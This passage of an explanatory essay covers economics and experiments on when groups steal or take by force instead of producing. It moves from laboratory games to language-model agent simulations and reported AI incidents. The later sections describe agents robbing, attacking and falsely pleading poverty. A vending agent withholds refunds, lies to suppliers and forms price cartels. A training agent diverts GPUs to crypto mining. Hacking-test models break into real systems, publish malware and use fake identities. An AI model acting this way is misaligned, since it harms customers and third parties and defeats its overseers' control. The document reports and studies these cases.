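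The effect was clearest for farm, forest and fish products. For minerals, metals, oil and gas, Ciccone found no significant effect, and the estimates suggested, if anything, fewer wars when prices rose. So the country-level data give some support to the opportunity cost effect and none to the rapacity effect. This need not contradict the findings from Colombia. A high oil price gives paramilitaries more reason to attack an oil town, but it also gives the national government more money for soldiers. Attacks may increase in one district without amounting to a new civil war.

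Some evidence goes against the opportunity cost effect. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), by Eli Berman, Michael Callen, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, compared districts of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines and found fewer insurgent attacks on the government and its allies where unemployment was higher. We would expect the opposite if unemployment led men to join insurgencies. One possible reason is that checkpoints and curfews both reduce attacks and destroy jobs. Another is that poor people sell information about insurgents for less money. The study has no outside shock to separate cause from effect, so it is weaker evidence than the coffee study, but it is a reason not to assume that jobs always reduce violence. Insurgents attacking an army may also care more about politics than about income.

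### Conditions that hold up

Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin pooled 46 natural experiments on prices and conflict in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (2021). On average, price changes had no effect on conflict, but higher farm prices reduced it, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people can dig up by hand increased it. A study that lumps all exports together could therefore easily find no effect.

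Low earnings from honest work are the best-supported reason that groups turn to force. The evidence comes from studies of coffee in Colombia, farm exports across Africa, and the droughts that preceded nomad attacks on China. This explanation applies most clearly to groups that need many recruits, because cheap labour lowers the cost of their attacks.

Richer loot also encourages taking, but mainly where the taker can reach it and nobody is strong enough to stop them. Colombian paramilitaries could reach a mayor's budget, and unconstrained governments could reach an oil field. Where armed groups were strong enough to stay, as at the coltan mines, richer loot led them to collect regular taxes after the initial fighting. A price rise can therefore increase taking without increasing plunder.

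Most of the evidence on time horizons comes from one study, though a careful one. Its findings fit the conduct of the East India Company's short-stay officials in Bengal. The FDLR case also shows that someone else's action can suddenly change a group's time horizon. An armed group may tax a village peacefully for years and plunder it the next month, so its past restraint helps predict its future conduct only while it still expects to stay.

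## Laboratory experiments with people who can produce, trade or steal

In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition, such as whether people can talk, and keep the rest the same. Since the late 1990s they have run games in which participants, mostly students, earn money by making goods or by taking what other players have made, with no police to prevent theft.

### Choosing to be a producer or a predator

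Duffy and Kim's *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (2003) tested Grossman and Kim's theory of producers and predators on 63 students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of 30 rounds, ten players chose privately whether to be producers or predators, which the instructions called only by the neutral labels "Type B" and "Type A". Producers divided their time between making goods and defending them, and predators took a share of whatever the producers made. Players could not talk or trade.

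If all ten players had produced and spent no time on defence, each would have earned $6 a round. But a single player who switched to predation would have earned $54. Duffy and Kim chose the payoffs so that selfish players should end up as seven predators and three producers, with the producers spending 70% of their time on defence. In the last ten rounds of three sessions, an average of 7.5 players chose predation, and producers spent 56% of their time on defence. Players earned about 59 cents a round, a tenth of the $6 they could each have earned if everyone had produced. In the session with the weakest defence, all ten players chose predation in two rounds, so nobody produced anything in those rounds.

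In three other sessions, an eleventh player set the defence level for all producers and earned the same as they did. Duffy and Kim call this player a government, though it could not punish anybody. By about the tenth round, these players had learned to set defence at 80%, the level at which producing pays better than predation whatever the others do. In the last ten rounds, there were on average 0.6 predators, and earnings were about $1.16. That was still less than a fifth of the maximum, because defence took up most of the producers' time.

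All three government players later tried lowering defence to 70%, hoping that everyone would go on producing so that they could gradually do without it. At 70%, however, a player who switches to predation while everyone else produces earns $2.26 instead of $1.80. Each time, between four and eight players became predators, in one case even after ten peaceful rounds in a row at 80%.

In the sessions without a government, 17 of the 30 players switched back and forth between producer and predator during the last ten rounds. Another 11 were predators in every one of those rounds, and two were always producers.

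### Guarding alone or together

Campos-Ortiz, Putterman and colleagues (2012), in *Security of Property as a Public Good*, ran a more flexible game with 555 students in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. Groups of five stayed together for 24 rounds. In each round, every player divided ten tokens between production, theft and defence. The first token a player put into production made 15 units of wealth, the second made 13, and returns fell until the tenth made 1. Putting all ten into production made 70 units. A token put into theft took 10 units from another player if it succeeded, and each token that player put into defence cut the thief's chance of success by ten percentage points.

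The fourth production token makes only 9 units, so a selfish player would spend three tokens on production and seven on theft. If everyone did this, the thefts would cancel out on average and each player would end the round with the 39 units that three production tokens make.

Real players stole much less. With only private defence available, they spent an average of 2.9 tokens on theft, 2.9 on defence and 4.3 on production, and earned 47 units a round. They lost a third of the possible output, mostly because they spent tokens on theft and defence instead of production. At the average level of defence, about seven in ten thefts would succeed, so a typical player took roughly 20 units a round from others and lost about as much to them.

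Other groups could also pay for shared defence. Each token protected all five members by six percentage points, but a member gained more by spending it on theft. Members contributed 1.5 tokens each at first, then soon gave less. Over the whole game, spending on theft averaged 2.0 tokens and earnings rose only to 50.

A third set of groups could vote to make contributions to a common defence compulsory. Requiring three tokens from everyone would have made production the best use of the other seven, giving each player 64 units. But majorities chose the compulsory scheme in only 64% of votes and often set the contribution too low, so average earnings were only about 54 units. When a group required two or three tokens, its members earned 59.

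### What talking changed

Purely selfish players should ignore promises that nobody can enforce. Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson studied such promises in a 2008 experiment on "Hobbesian jungles", named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought life without government would be a war of all against all. According to Campos-Ortiz and colleagues, participants first played without rules and could then pledge support for a non-binding agreement not to steal.

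In *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma*, Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues (2016) compared the 185 students who had played the game with voluntary shared defence to 395 others who played it with an anonymous chat room, where they could talk freely. The chat room opened for four minutes before the first round and for shorter periods during five breaks.

| Version of the game | Tokens spent on theft | Tokens spent on production | Average earnings (maximum 70) |
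| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction for selfish players without compulsory defence | 7 | 3 | 39 |
| Private defence only | 2.9 | 4.3 | 47 |
| Voluntary shared defence | 2.0 | 4.8 | 50 |
| Vote on compulsory defence | No clear change from voluntary defence | Higher than with voluntary defence | 54 |
| Voluntary shared defence, with chat | 0.9 | 8.1 | 63 |
| The same, but with thieves harder to identify | 0.9 | 7.6 | 61 |

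Talking therefore helped more than the vote, even though only the vote could have changed what a selfish player should do. At least 17 of the 79 groups that could talk never attempted a theft, and ten put every token into production for all 24 rounds. None of the 37 groups that could not talk averaged more than seven tokens on production.

Fear of retaliation might explain this, since a group could agree to rob anyone who stole. To check, Ahn and colleagues kept participants in 39 of the groups from seeing who had gained from theft. These groups did about as well as the rest. Groups that talked more about punishing thieves also did no better than others. Ahn and colleagues think that many participants believed one another's promises and disliked breaking their own.

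Chat also helped dishonest players. Players had different numbers in the chat room and in the game, so nobody could connect a promise with a theft. In one Mexican group, a player agreed that everyone should produce, stole in the first round, and then asked, "didn't we say 'no stealing' and stuff?" He later urged the others to pay for shared defence and was among the first to stop paying. In an Austrian group, the main thief earned 6% more than the group's average but 9% less than he would have if everyone had produced.

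Even in the groups that could talk, production fell in the last few rounds. Everyone knew when the game would end, so a reputation for honesty was worth little by then. The FDLR in Congo also turned to plunder when it could no longer expect to keep collecting taxes, though its fighters had far more at stake.

### Turning theft into trade

Players in the games described above could not exchange goods. In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010), participants in a small virtual economy could specialise and trade, but could also take each other's goods at no cost. They produced red and blue items and earned cash for those that ended up in their virtual houses.

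Some groups came to respect property without outside enforcement. They organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, and persuaded one another that everyone would be better off without theft. They also had to show by their actions that they meant it. Letting players protect their own goods tended to make outcomes worse. This fits results from Pittsburgh, where producers who chose their own defence often chose too little, and a common level strong enough to deter predators worked much better. Guarding can also be a sign of distrust. Ahn and colleagues found more theft in groups whose first plan included shared defence, perhaps because their members trusted each other less from the start.

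A later paper, Kimbrough's *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (2010), reports that participants in five of six sessions developed a custom of "mutual taking", in which partners took each other's goods by agreement. This form of exchange displaced theft. Kimbrough had tried to predict the results with simple computer programs that traded as people did when property was secure, but the programs did not predict the custom. The holders agreed to the takings and gained from them, so the players were using the economic means, and an observer who counted every taking as theft would have misread these sessions.

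Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) saw a similar change in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*. Players had plenty at different times and could give, take or defend. Many took at first, and both sides lost something if the holder resisted. Over time they began giving to each other in turn, although the instructions had not suggested it.

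Peace was harder to reach in other experiments. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson let participants use a good to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Allowing people to form groups and pool their resources did not increase cooperation, and may have made conflict worse. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson found that people who had first played without enforced property rights were later worse at developing long-distance trade between three villages.

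Stable respect for property can therefore develop without an enforcer, but it does not always. Meeting the same people repeatedly was not enough to produce it in the five-country game, where the silent groups met 24 times and stole more as the game went on. Kaplan's players, by contrast, learned to share. Neither experiment compared repeated meetings with single ones, so we cannot tell from them how much repetition contributed.

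### When some players are stronger

Several experiments varied the players' strength or the effectiveness of force. In 1998 Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith gave pairs of players unequal resources to divide between production and fighting over the output. Duffy and Kim report that these players produced less when fighting became more effective, and that under some rules the poorer player closed part of the gap, as the paradox of power predicts. In a 2001 experiment by Carter and Anderton, one player divided resources between production and defence, and then the other decided how much to raid. Players raided more when attacks became more effective against defences. In both experiments, behaviour changed in the direction that contest models predict.

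*Competition or Collusion* describes a game with a permanent divide between elites, who could use violence, and peasants, who paid them tribute. Elites fought each other much more when they had greater access to peasants, and took more tribute when access was limited. This bears on Thompson's suggestion that people could protect themselves from one powerful AI by moving to another, because the conditions that kept tribute lower in the game also brought more violence among the elites.

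### Norms and stakes

Participants arrive with views about stealing. Players in one red-and-blue game earn cash for the items moved to their houses, according to the instructions quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (2023). At demonstrations of such a game, students scolded each other into playing fair in a chat room, according to Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010). In the version of the five-country game with only private defence, 38% of the American students but 7% of the Mongolians spent nothing on theft in the first round. They had not yet seen how anyone else behaved, so the difference must come mostly from what they believed or valued beforehand.

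These scruples are real but limited. In *Thou shalt not steal*, Faillo, Rizzolli and Tontrup let people take lottery scratchcards that others legally owned and had brought from outside the laboratory. They found only a weak aversion to taking. In *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020), participants respected possession most consistently when the holder had earned what they held. In *Property is Dummy Proof*, Bar-Gill and Engel (2020) found that without strong property rights a large majority took another person's good. Anyone who expected the owner to take the good back would have had no reason to take it, so this is also evidence that people do not always think ahead.

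The law may shape these attitudes too. In an earlier experiment that Fabbri et al. (2024) describe, introducing formal property rights in Benin reduced how much villagers took from people in their own village.

An agent without scruples might therefore steal more than these students did, though not necessarily at once. Ahn and colleagues point out that even a completely selfish player might pretend to be cooperative for as many as 23 of the 24 rounds, if this encouraged others to cooperate. Good behaviour in the early rounds does not distinguish such a player from an honest one.

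The stakes were also small. American students in the chat study earned about $21 from the game, plus $5 for turning up. At the demonstrations, participants laughed as they took each other's goods. Wilson, quoted by Chapman University, explained that they were amazed at how precarious respect for property was. People might be more careful if their savings were at stake, or more ruthless if they were hungry.

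Players also had no way to win permanently. In the five-country game, a player who had lost everything still received ten new tokens in the next round, the same as the most successful thief. Players received their stolen wealth as cash at the end, but they could not use it to buy more tokens or stronger weapons. The experiments are therefore better evidence about repeated theft among people of similar strength than about a seizure that leaves its victims unable to recover.

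## Simulations in which AI agents can farm, trade, share or rob

Researchers have also run games of production and theft with language-model agents instead of students. Each agent is a program that describes a situation to a language model, carries out the action the model picks, and repeats. The description is the model's only information about the situation, so changing a few words in it can change what the agent does.

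### Robbery and submission among nine agents

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, gave each of nine agents ten units of land and two units of food. All nine ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Each day, every agent ate one unit of food and chose whether to farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or donate. The victim of a robbery could fight or concede. A typical difference in strength gave the stronger side less than a 60% chance of winning a fight.

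In one run that Dai and colleagues plotted day by day, robberies at first made up more than 60% of actions. Across 85 runs, robberies averaged 39% of actions until every agent had accepted the same ruler, and 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74%, and trade offers from 13% to 23%. Agents accepted only about a third of the offers in either period, and they never donated anything.

The ruler emerged from the robberies. An agent that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate, and the robber could take from it at will in return for protecting it from others. If the robber later conceded to a stronger agent, its subordinates came under that agent too. In the plotted run, all the agents had the same ruler by day 21. Dai and colleagues compare this to Hobbes's theory that people end such violence by submitting to a sovereign. But under these rules groups could merge but never split,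 so a single ruler was likely to emerge if agents conceded at all. The instructions also listed independent agents and superiors as possible robbery victims, but not fellow subordinates, which may explain much of the later peace.

The agents' instructions explain the early robberies better than hunger does. A day's farming yielded five units of food on average, five times what an agent ate. Dai and colleagues told the agents that they were self-centred, that no ethical considerations restrained them, and that glory mattered more than survival. They also told them that robbery, unlike farming, could raise their social position. An agent with less than one unit of food had to rob. When the researchers restricted the model to its more probable answers, the agents only robbed and resisted robbery. Changing the numbers that set each agent's aggressiveness and covetousness made little difference.

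The agents responded to experience, waiting longer before robbing again if their last victim had fought back than if it had conceded. They normally remembered their last 30 events. With a memory of only one day, they took more than 90 days on average to accept a common ruler, and tended to repeat their attacks until they had nothing left.

### Killing for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave eight newer models much less direction. They adapted Sugarscape, a computer model from the 1990s in which simple programs compete for resources on a grid. Agents use energy to move, gain it from food and die when it runs out. They can also reproduce, share energy, or attack a neighbour for its energy.

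The prompt gave the agents no goal, not even survival. But it mentioned that they could "attack and kill" others for energy, and the form they filled in at every step had a line for attacks. The agents behaved similarly in preliminary trials with milder wording, such as "attack" alone.

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Masumori and Ikegami tested the default prompt and a version with an added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows the proportion of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

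| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked ("game") | Shared ("game") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

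Every figure is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials for each model and wording. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the default prompt and in one of six with the added sentence. A difference that large would arise about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

These agents could not use economic means, because there was nothing to gather. They also gave up nothing by attacking, since they could attack and move in the same step. An agent that cared only about its own survival would have had little reason to hold back, yet five of the eight models never attacked under either wording. Training had presumably made them reluctant to kill, or at least to describe themselves killing.

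Some agents attacked others even without extreme scarcity. In longer runs with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked more when they shared less, and GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly tried to reproduce. These runs differ from the two-agent test in many ways besides scarcity, so comparing their attack rates would not isolate its effect.

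Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct, but another of their tests makes that doubtful. They told agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond a deadly poison zone. GPT-4o agents obeyed in a third of the trials, which fits the theory. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents obeyed in all of them, although the same model attacked its neighbour in half of the starvation trials.

### Working for energy, with no way to steal it

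In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), Zhang and Shang tested whether agents would develop an economy without being told to trade. They ran 24 worlds for 25 days each, with six agents per world, using GPT and DeepSeek models. Agents started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to keep running, plus a little more each time they called the model. They could earn energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but only three were available each day. They could also talk, vote, stand for office and give energy away.

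In the 12 main worlds, which had puzzles, the agents made 86 energy transfers. Of these, 30 kept alive a recipient that could not otherwise have met the next day's energy charge. Some agents also lent to each other and repaid the loans. In a separate world without puzzles, the agents talked and held elections but never transferred any energy.

However, none of these agents could steal. The peaceful economy shows that the models could use the economic means without a script, but not whether they preferred it to seizure.

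Control over the puzzles was the nearest thing to the political means. In half of the main worlds, the winner of an election decided who got to work. In the other half, agents held the same elections but a computer assigned the work at random. Inequality in work and energy was 0.085 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, where the winner had real control, and winners gave themselves more of the work. They also left fewer days' work unassigned than the computer did, so the other agents gained something from having them in charge.

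Candidates offered work in return for votes. One promised a supporter a puzzle, but after winning gave all three puzzles to other agents, and later admitted breaking the promise. Zhang and Shang found only two clear breaches and 15 kept promises in the 24 worlds. Most promises never came due.

In four other worlds, agents still had an energy balance but could no longer die by running out. Transfers fell to one, from 41 in the matching worlds where running out could kill them. But the agents still contested elections and traded promises of work for votes, competing for control of the work even when they did not need the income to survive.

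*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tested sabotage, which is closer to an attack. Five small models earned energy by answering exam questions, and could also donate energy or do nothing. In one version, an agent could also spend 10 units to cancel the reward for a job. Only one agent did this, four times, and only when the researchers had told each agent to maximise its own energy. Sabotage brought the agent nothing directly and used up a turn in which it could have tried to earn between 200 and 800 units. The agents may therefore have avoided sabotage because they were reluctant to do harm, or because they expected to gain more by working.

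### A town where theft was illegal

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where AI agents could earn or steal credits, which they needed to recharge their energy. The town had five versions, each with ten agents and meant to run for 15 days. Four each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents could earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant, or steal up to ten at a time from someone nearby. Witnesses would know who the thief was.

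Emergence AI published the crime totals for its own project, *Emergence World*. The totals count assaults, thefts and fires together. The last column comes from Akkil and colleagues, who checked agents' pleas for help against the record of what each agent held.

| Population | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed false pleas of poverty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |
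| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |

The Grok agents committed their crimes in about four days, before the last of them died. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they failed to do what they needed to survive, and all died within a week. Inactivity explains their low crime count better than respect for property does.

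The Claude agents never stole, but some told neighbours that they had no credits and would shut down, although they still had unspent credits. The 18 false pleas came from at most about six episodes, because a lie told to five neighbours was counted five times. A donor who believes such a lie gives up credits they might otherwise have refused to give, and a count of thefts misses this.

Much of the violence had little to do with acquiring anything. Akkil and colleagues break down 237 offences in the mixed town by agent, fewer than the company's total of 352. Only 24 were thefts. Another 55 were fires, which brought the arsonist no credits, and the rest were assaults or threats. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 20 of the thefts and set 53 of the fires, while the third stole nothing.

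A Claude agent called Kade committed two of the other thefts, both from Flora, an agent that had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade threatened Flora before the thefts. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, but retaliation explains this case at least as well, since Kade stole from nobody else.

How often agents broke rules or attacked clearly depended on the model. An agent given the role of "risk researcher" broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions in the Grok town and in none of them in the Claude town. Claude models were also the least aggressive on Masumori and Ikegami's grid, where Gemini models attacked in half of the default trials. But models from the same company can behave very differently, since GPT-4o attacked in most of its trials and GPT-4.1 in none. The town results come from one representative run of each version, using cheaper models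 than the companies' best.

### Whether the agents are playing a part

Language models learn from human writing, including many stories about starving castaways and bandits. An agent told that it is about to die, with a weaker neighbour nearby, may rob the neighbour because characters in such stories often do. On this view, the model is continuing a familiar story, so the robberies don't show what it would do to get resources.

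Akkil and colleagues wrote several prompts that invite crime. They warned their agents that theft was "illegal, risky", but told one character to "Take what you can". They described arson as something to use only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". They listed punching among the ways to restore an agent's influence, though they called it criminal.

In some studies, the researchers assigned the agents' motives. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, placed selfish and cooperative agents in a hunter-gatherer world where they could hunt, share, rob or fight. The selfish agents fared badly across 20 runs. Zhou and colleagues say that individual agents were following instructions, so the results concern which kinds of conduct succeed in that world, not which kind a model would choose.

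Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no existing simulation is a fully valid society of agents. In such a society, large numbers of agents would interact over time under shared rules, with their own objectives and real autonomy. They point out that trading programs that rigidly follow a firm's strategy form a society of firms rather than of programs. By the same reasoning, if an agent robs because it was prompted to, the robbery is better evidence about whoever wrote the prompt than about the agent.

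A system playing a desperate thief would empty a real account just as effectively as one that wanted the money, so the conduct could still do harm even if the objection is right. But the objection matters for prediction, because in the economic models an agent takes more when taking yields more, whereas an agent playing a part may take more when its situation sounds more like a robbery, even if the payoffs are the same. GPT-4o's apparent response to one sentence about a game is consistent with role-playing, though the sample was tiny.

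A model may also be playing a role when it shows restraint. If it has learned to describe itself as helpful, it may share its last energy in a grid simulation because a helpful character would, so peaceful results deserve as much suspicion as violent ones.

The penalties were also fictional. Students in the laboratory took home less money if they lost their goods, but when a simulated agent dies, the program stops calling the model and the model loses nothing. These studies therefore measure how models respond to descriptions of gain and loss. Those responses may still predict behaviour in real tasks, where models also work from descriptions, but the simulations alone cannot establish that they do.

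### Conditions tested so far

Scarcity has received the most attention. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs, the three smallest models still earned more than they spent if each agent worked for itself. But the researchers offered sabotage only in a separate test with the usual number of jobs, so their results don't show whether scarcity makes it more common. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) is better designed to answer this question because it includes scarce, moderate and abundant supplies in a world where agents can share fairly, cooperate or exploit resources in ways that harm people.

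The effect of enforcement is harder to judge. Robbery fell after Dai and colleagues' agents accepted a ruler, but the ruler changed both whom agents were allowed to rob and how well they were protected. In the town, every population faced the same rules, so the effect of different rules can't be compared. *Law in Silico* (2025) varied whether simulated people received information about punishment. Each played a person with an assigned background and made a single decision about a described crime, such as shoplifting from a luxury store. That tests how well a model imitates people, and the imitation can be poor. In one country, one set of agents stole at about 60 times the real rate.

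None of these studies isolated the effect of a short horizon. Dai and colleagues shortened the agents' memory, but that limits how far back an agent can look, not how patient it is. A direct test would let one agent collect a regular tax from others, then tell it in some runs that it would lose control in three days. If it plundered them only in those runs, it would be acting like the FDLR in Congo. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with different wording to check that the agent was responding to the deadline and not to a story about a fallen warlord.

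## What AI systems have done when they could take resources

AI systems also do work that resembles real jobs, and a few have had access to real computers and real people. In 2025 and 2026, developers and testers described several cases in which a system took, or tried to take, something nobody had given it.

### Running a vending business

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI, has language models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, each model starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers, and its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance.

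Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made about $5,478, Inc. reported. Most of this money must have come from selling snacks and drinks, which is the economic means. But Opus 4.6 also offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then chose not to pay it. In a year-end review that Claude World quotes, the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successes and reported saving hundreds of dollars. It also got a 40% discount from a supplier by falsely claiming to buy from no one else.

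Keeping the money for a faulty product is a small example of the political means. The discount is harder to classify because the supplier agreed to it, and may have preferred it to losing the sale, but did so based on false information.

Andon Labs also runs an "Arena", in which several models operate machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. There, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel. A cartel takes from customers the same way as the salt company's monopoly.

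Later models have not improved steadily. Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests and paid none of them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels and that the company could find no deception, but the model also earned less. The misconduct returned in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, where Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the Arena, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

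In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 earned a record average of $11,182 when it ran the business alone. In the Arena, it fixed prices with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5, which had about $7,000.

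Cheating did not reliably raise a model's earnings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more in the Arena than Opus 4.7, even though it refunded every customer and quoted prices truthfully to suppliers. It did join cartels. These comparisons can't show how much any model gained by cheating, because the models also differ in business skill. An instruction to do "whatever it takes" also invites misconduct, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 worked towards the same goal without the lies.

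AIs running shops with real money have had more trouble keeping it. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts a test with *Wall Street Journal* staff in which an AI with $1,000 to run a kiosk bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke. Mona, an agent that Andon Labs put in charge of a real shop, did better. It made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, according to Distill Intelligence, though it lost money on a publicity event.

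### Cryptocurrency mining during training

A team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent called ROME to write software and operate computers. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that a firewall detected training servers probing the company's internal network and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

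The team first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but the alerts recurred across several training runs. The engineers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They could see in the logs that the agent had started the actions itself. It had diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency, and in one case it had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

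No prompt asked for any of this, and the tasks didn't require it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) also classes both actions as outside the agent's authority. Alibaba paid for the processors and lost the use of them, so this was seizure, even though the agent then used them to produce something.

The agent's reason for mining is less clear. The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. But mining is instrumentally useful only to an agent that can use the money, and the team doesn't mention any attempt to spend it. The agent may have been gathering resources, as instrumental convergence would predict. Or it may have copied something that people often do with other people's servers, and that its training text probably described many times. The team didn't say whose account received the coins or how many episodes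 involved mining, and both details would help. The case is good evidence that training can produce theft nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing wealth.

The team responded by creating training examples in which an agent meets similar temptations and stays within its limits.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Developers often test a model's hacking skill by asking it to find hidden data in a simulated network. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models working on such exercises broke into real systems. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits.

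The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations. The model needed a phone number to register an email account, and the number cost money. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service. It then published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database.

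This is close to Omohundro's chess robot, which would seek money only because it would help it win. Mythos 5 had no money of its own, so it could not have paid for the phone number honestly. It stopped looking for money once it found a free way to get an account, but it used the account to cause further harm.

The other models responded differently to signs that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's. It copied user data and deleted records. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its targets were real, but carried on in most re-runs. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying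 and failing to abandon its task.

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence against this barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in a way that let it continue. If so, the threat of punishment may not deter such a model, because it can conclude in the same way that neither the victim nor the police are real.

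The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar conduct in its own tests that July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

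In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Some of AISI's prompts had wrongly implied that the exercise had no solution within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had explicitly told them not to deceive people. One agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used.

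*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., October 2026) reports on simulated replays of the incident. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though less prominently. According to AISI (2026), telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

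Newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The same question arises with Anthropic's simulation of its own Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action there about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

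### Taking for the task and taking beyond it

| Case | Assigned task | Was a permitted route open? | What the system took or sought | Newer models or later steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vending businesses | Maximise a simulated bank balance | Yes, selling goods | Refunds it owed, discounts won by lying, cartel prices | Better, then worse again |
| ROME | Practice tasks during training | Yes, the tasks did not need mining | Computing power | The team added safety training |
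| Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | Find hidden data | Apparently not | Payment credentials, cryptocurrency, access to outside systems | Fewer harmful actions in an imitation |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic's test | Find hidden data | Unclear | A real company's user data | Not tested separately |
| Mythos 5, AISI's test | Find hidden data | In some runs | Approval for harmful code | Fewer attacks in replays |

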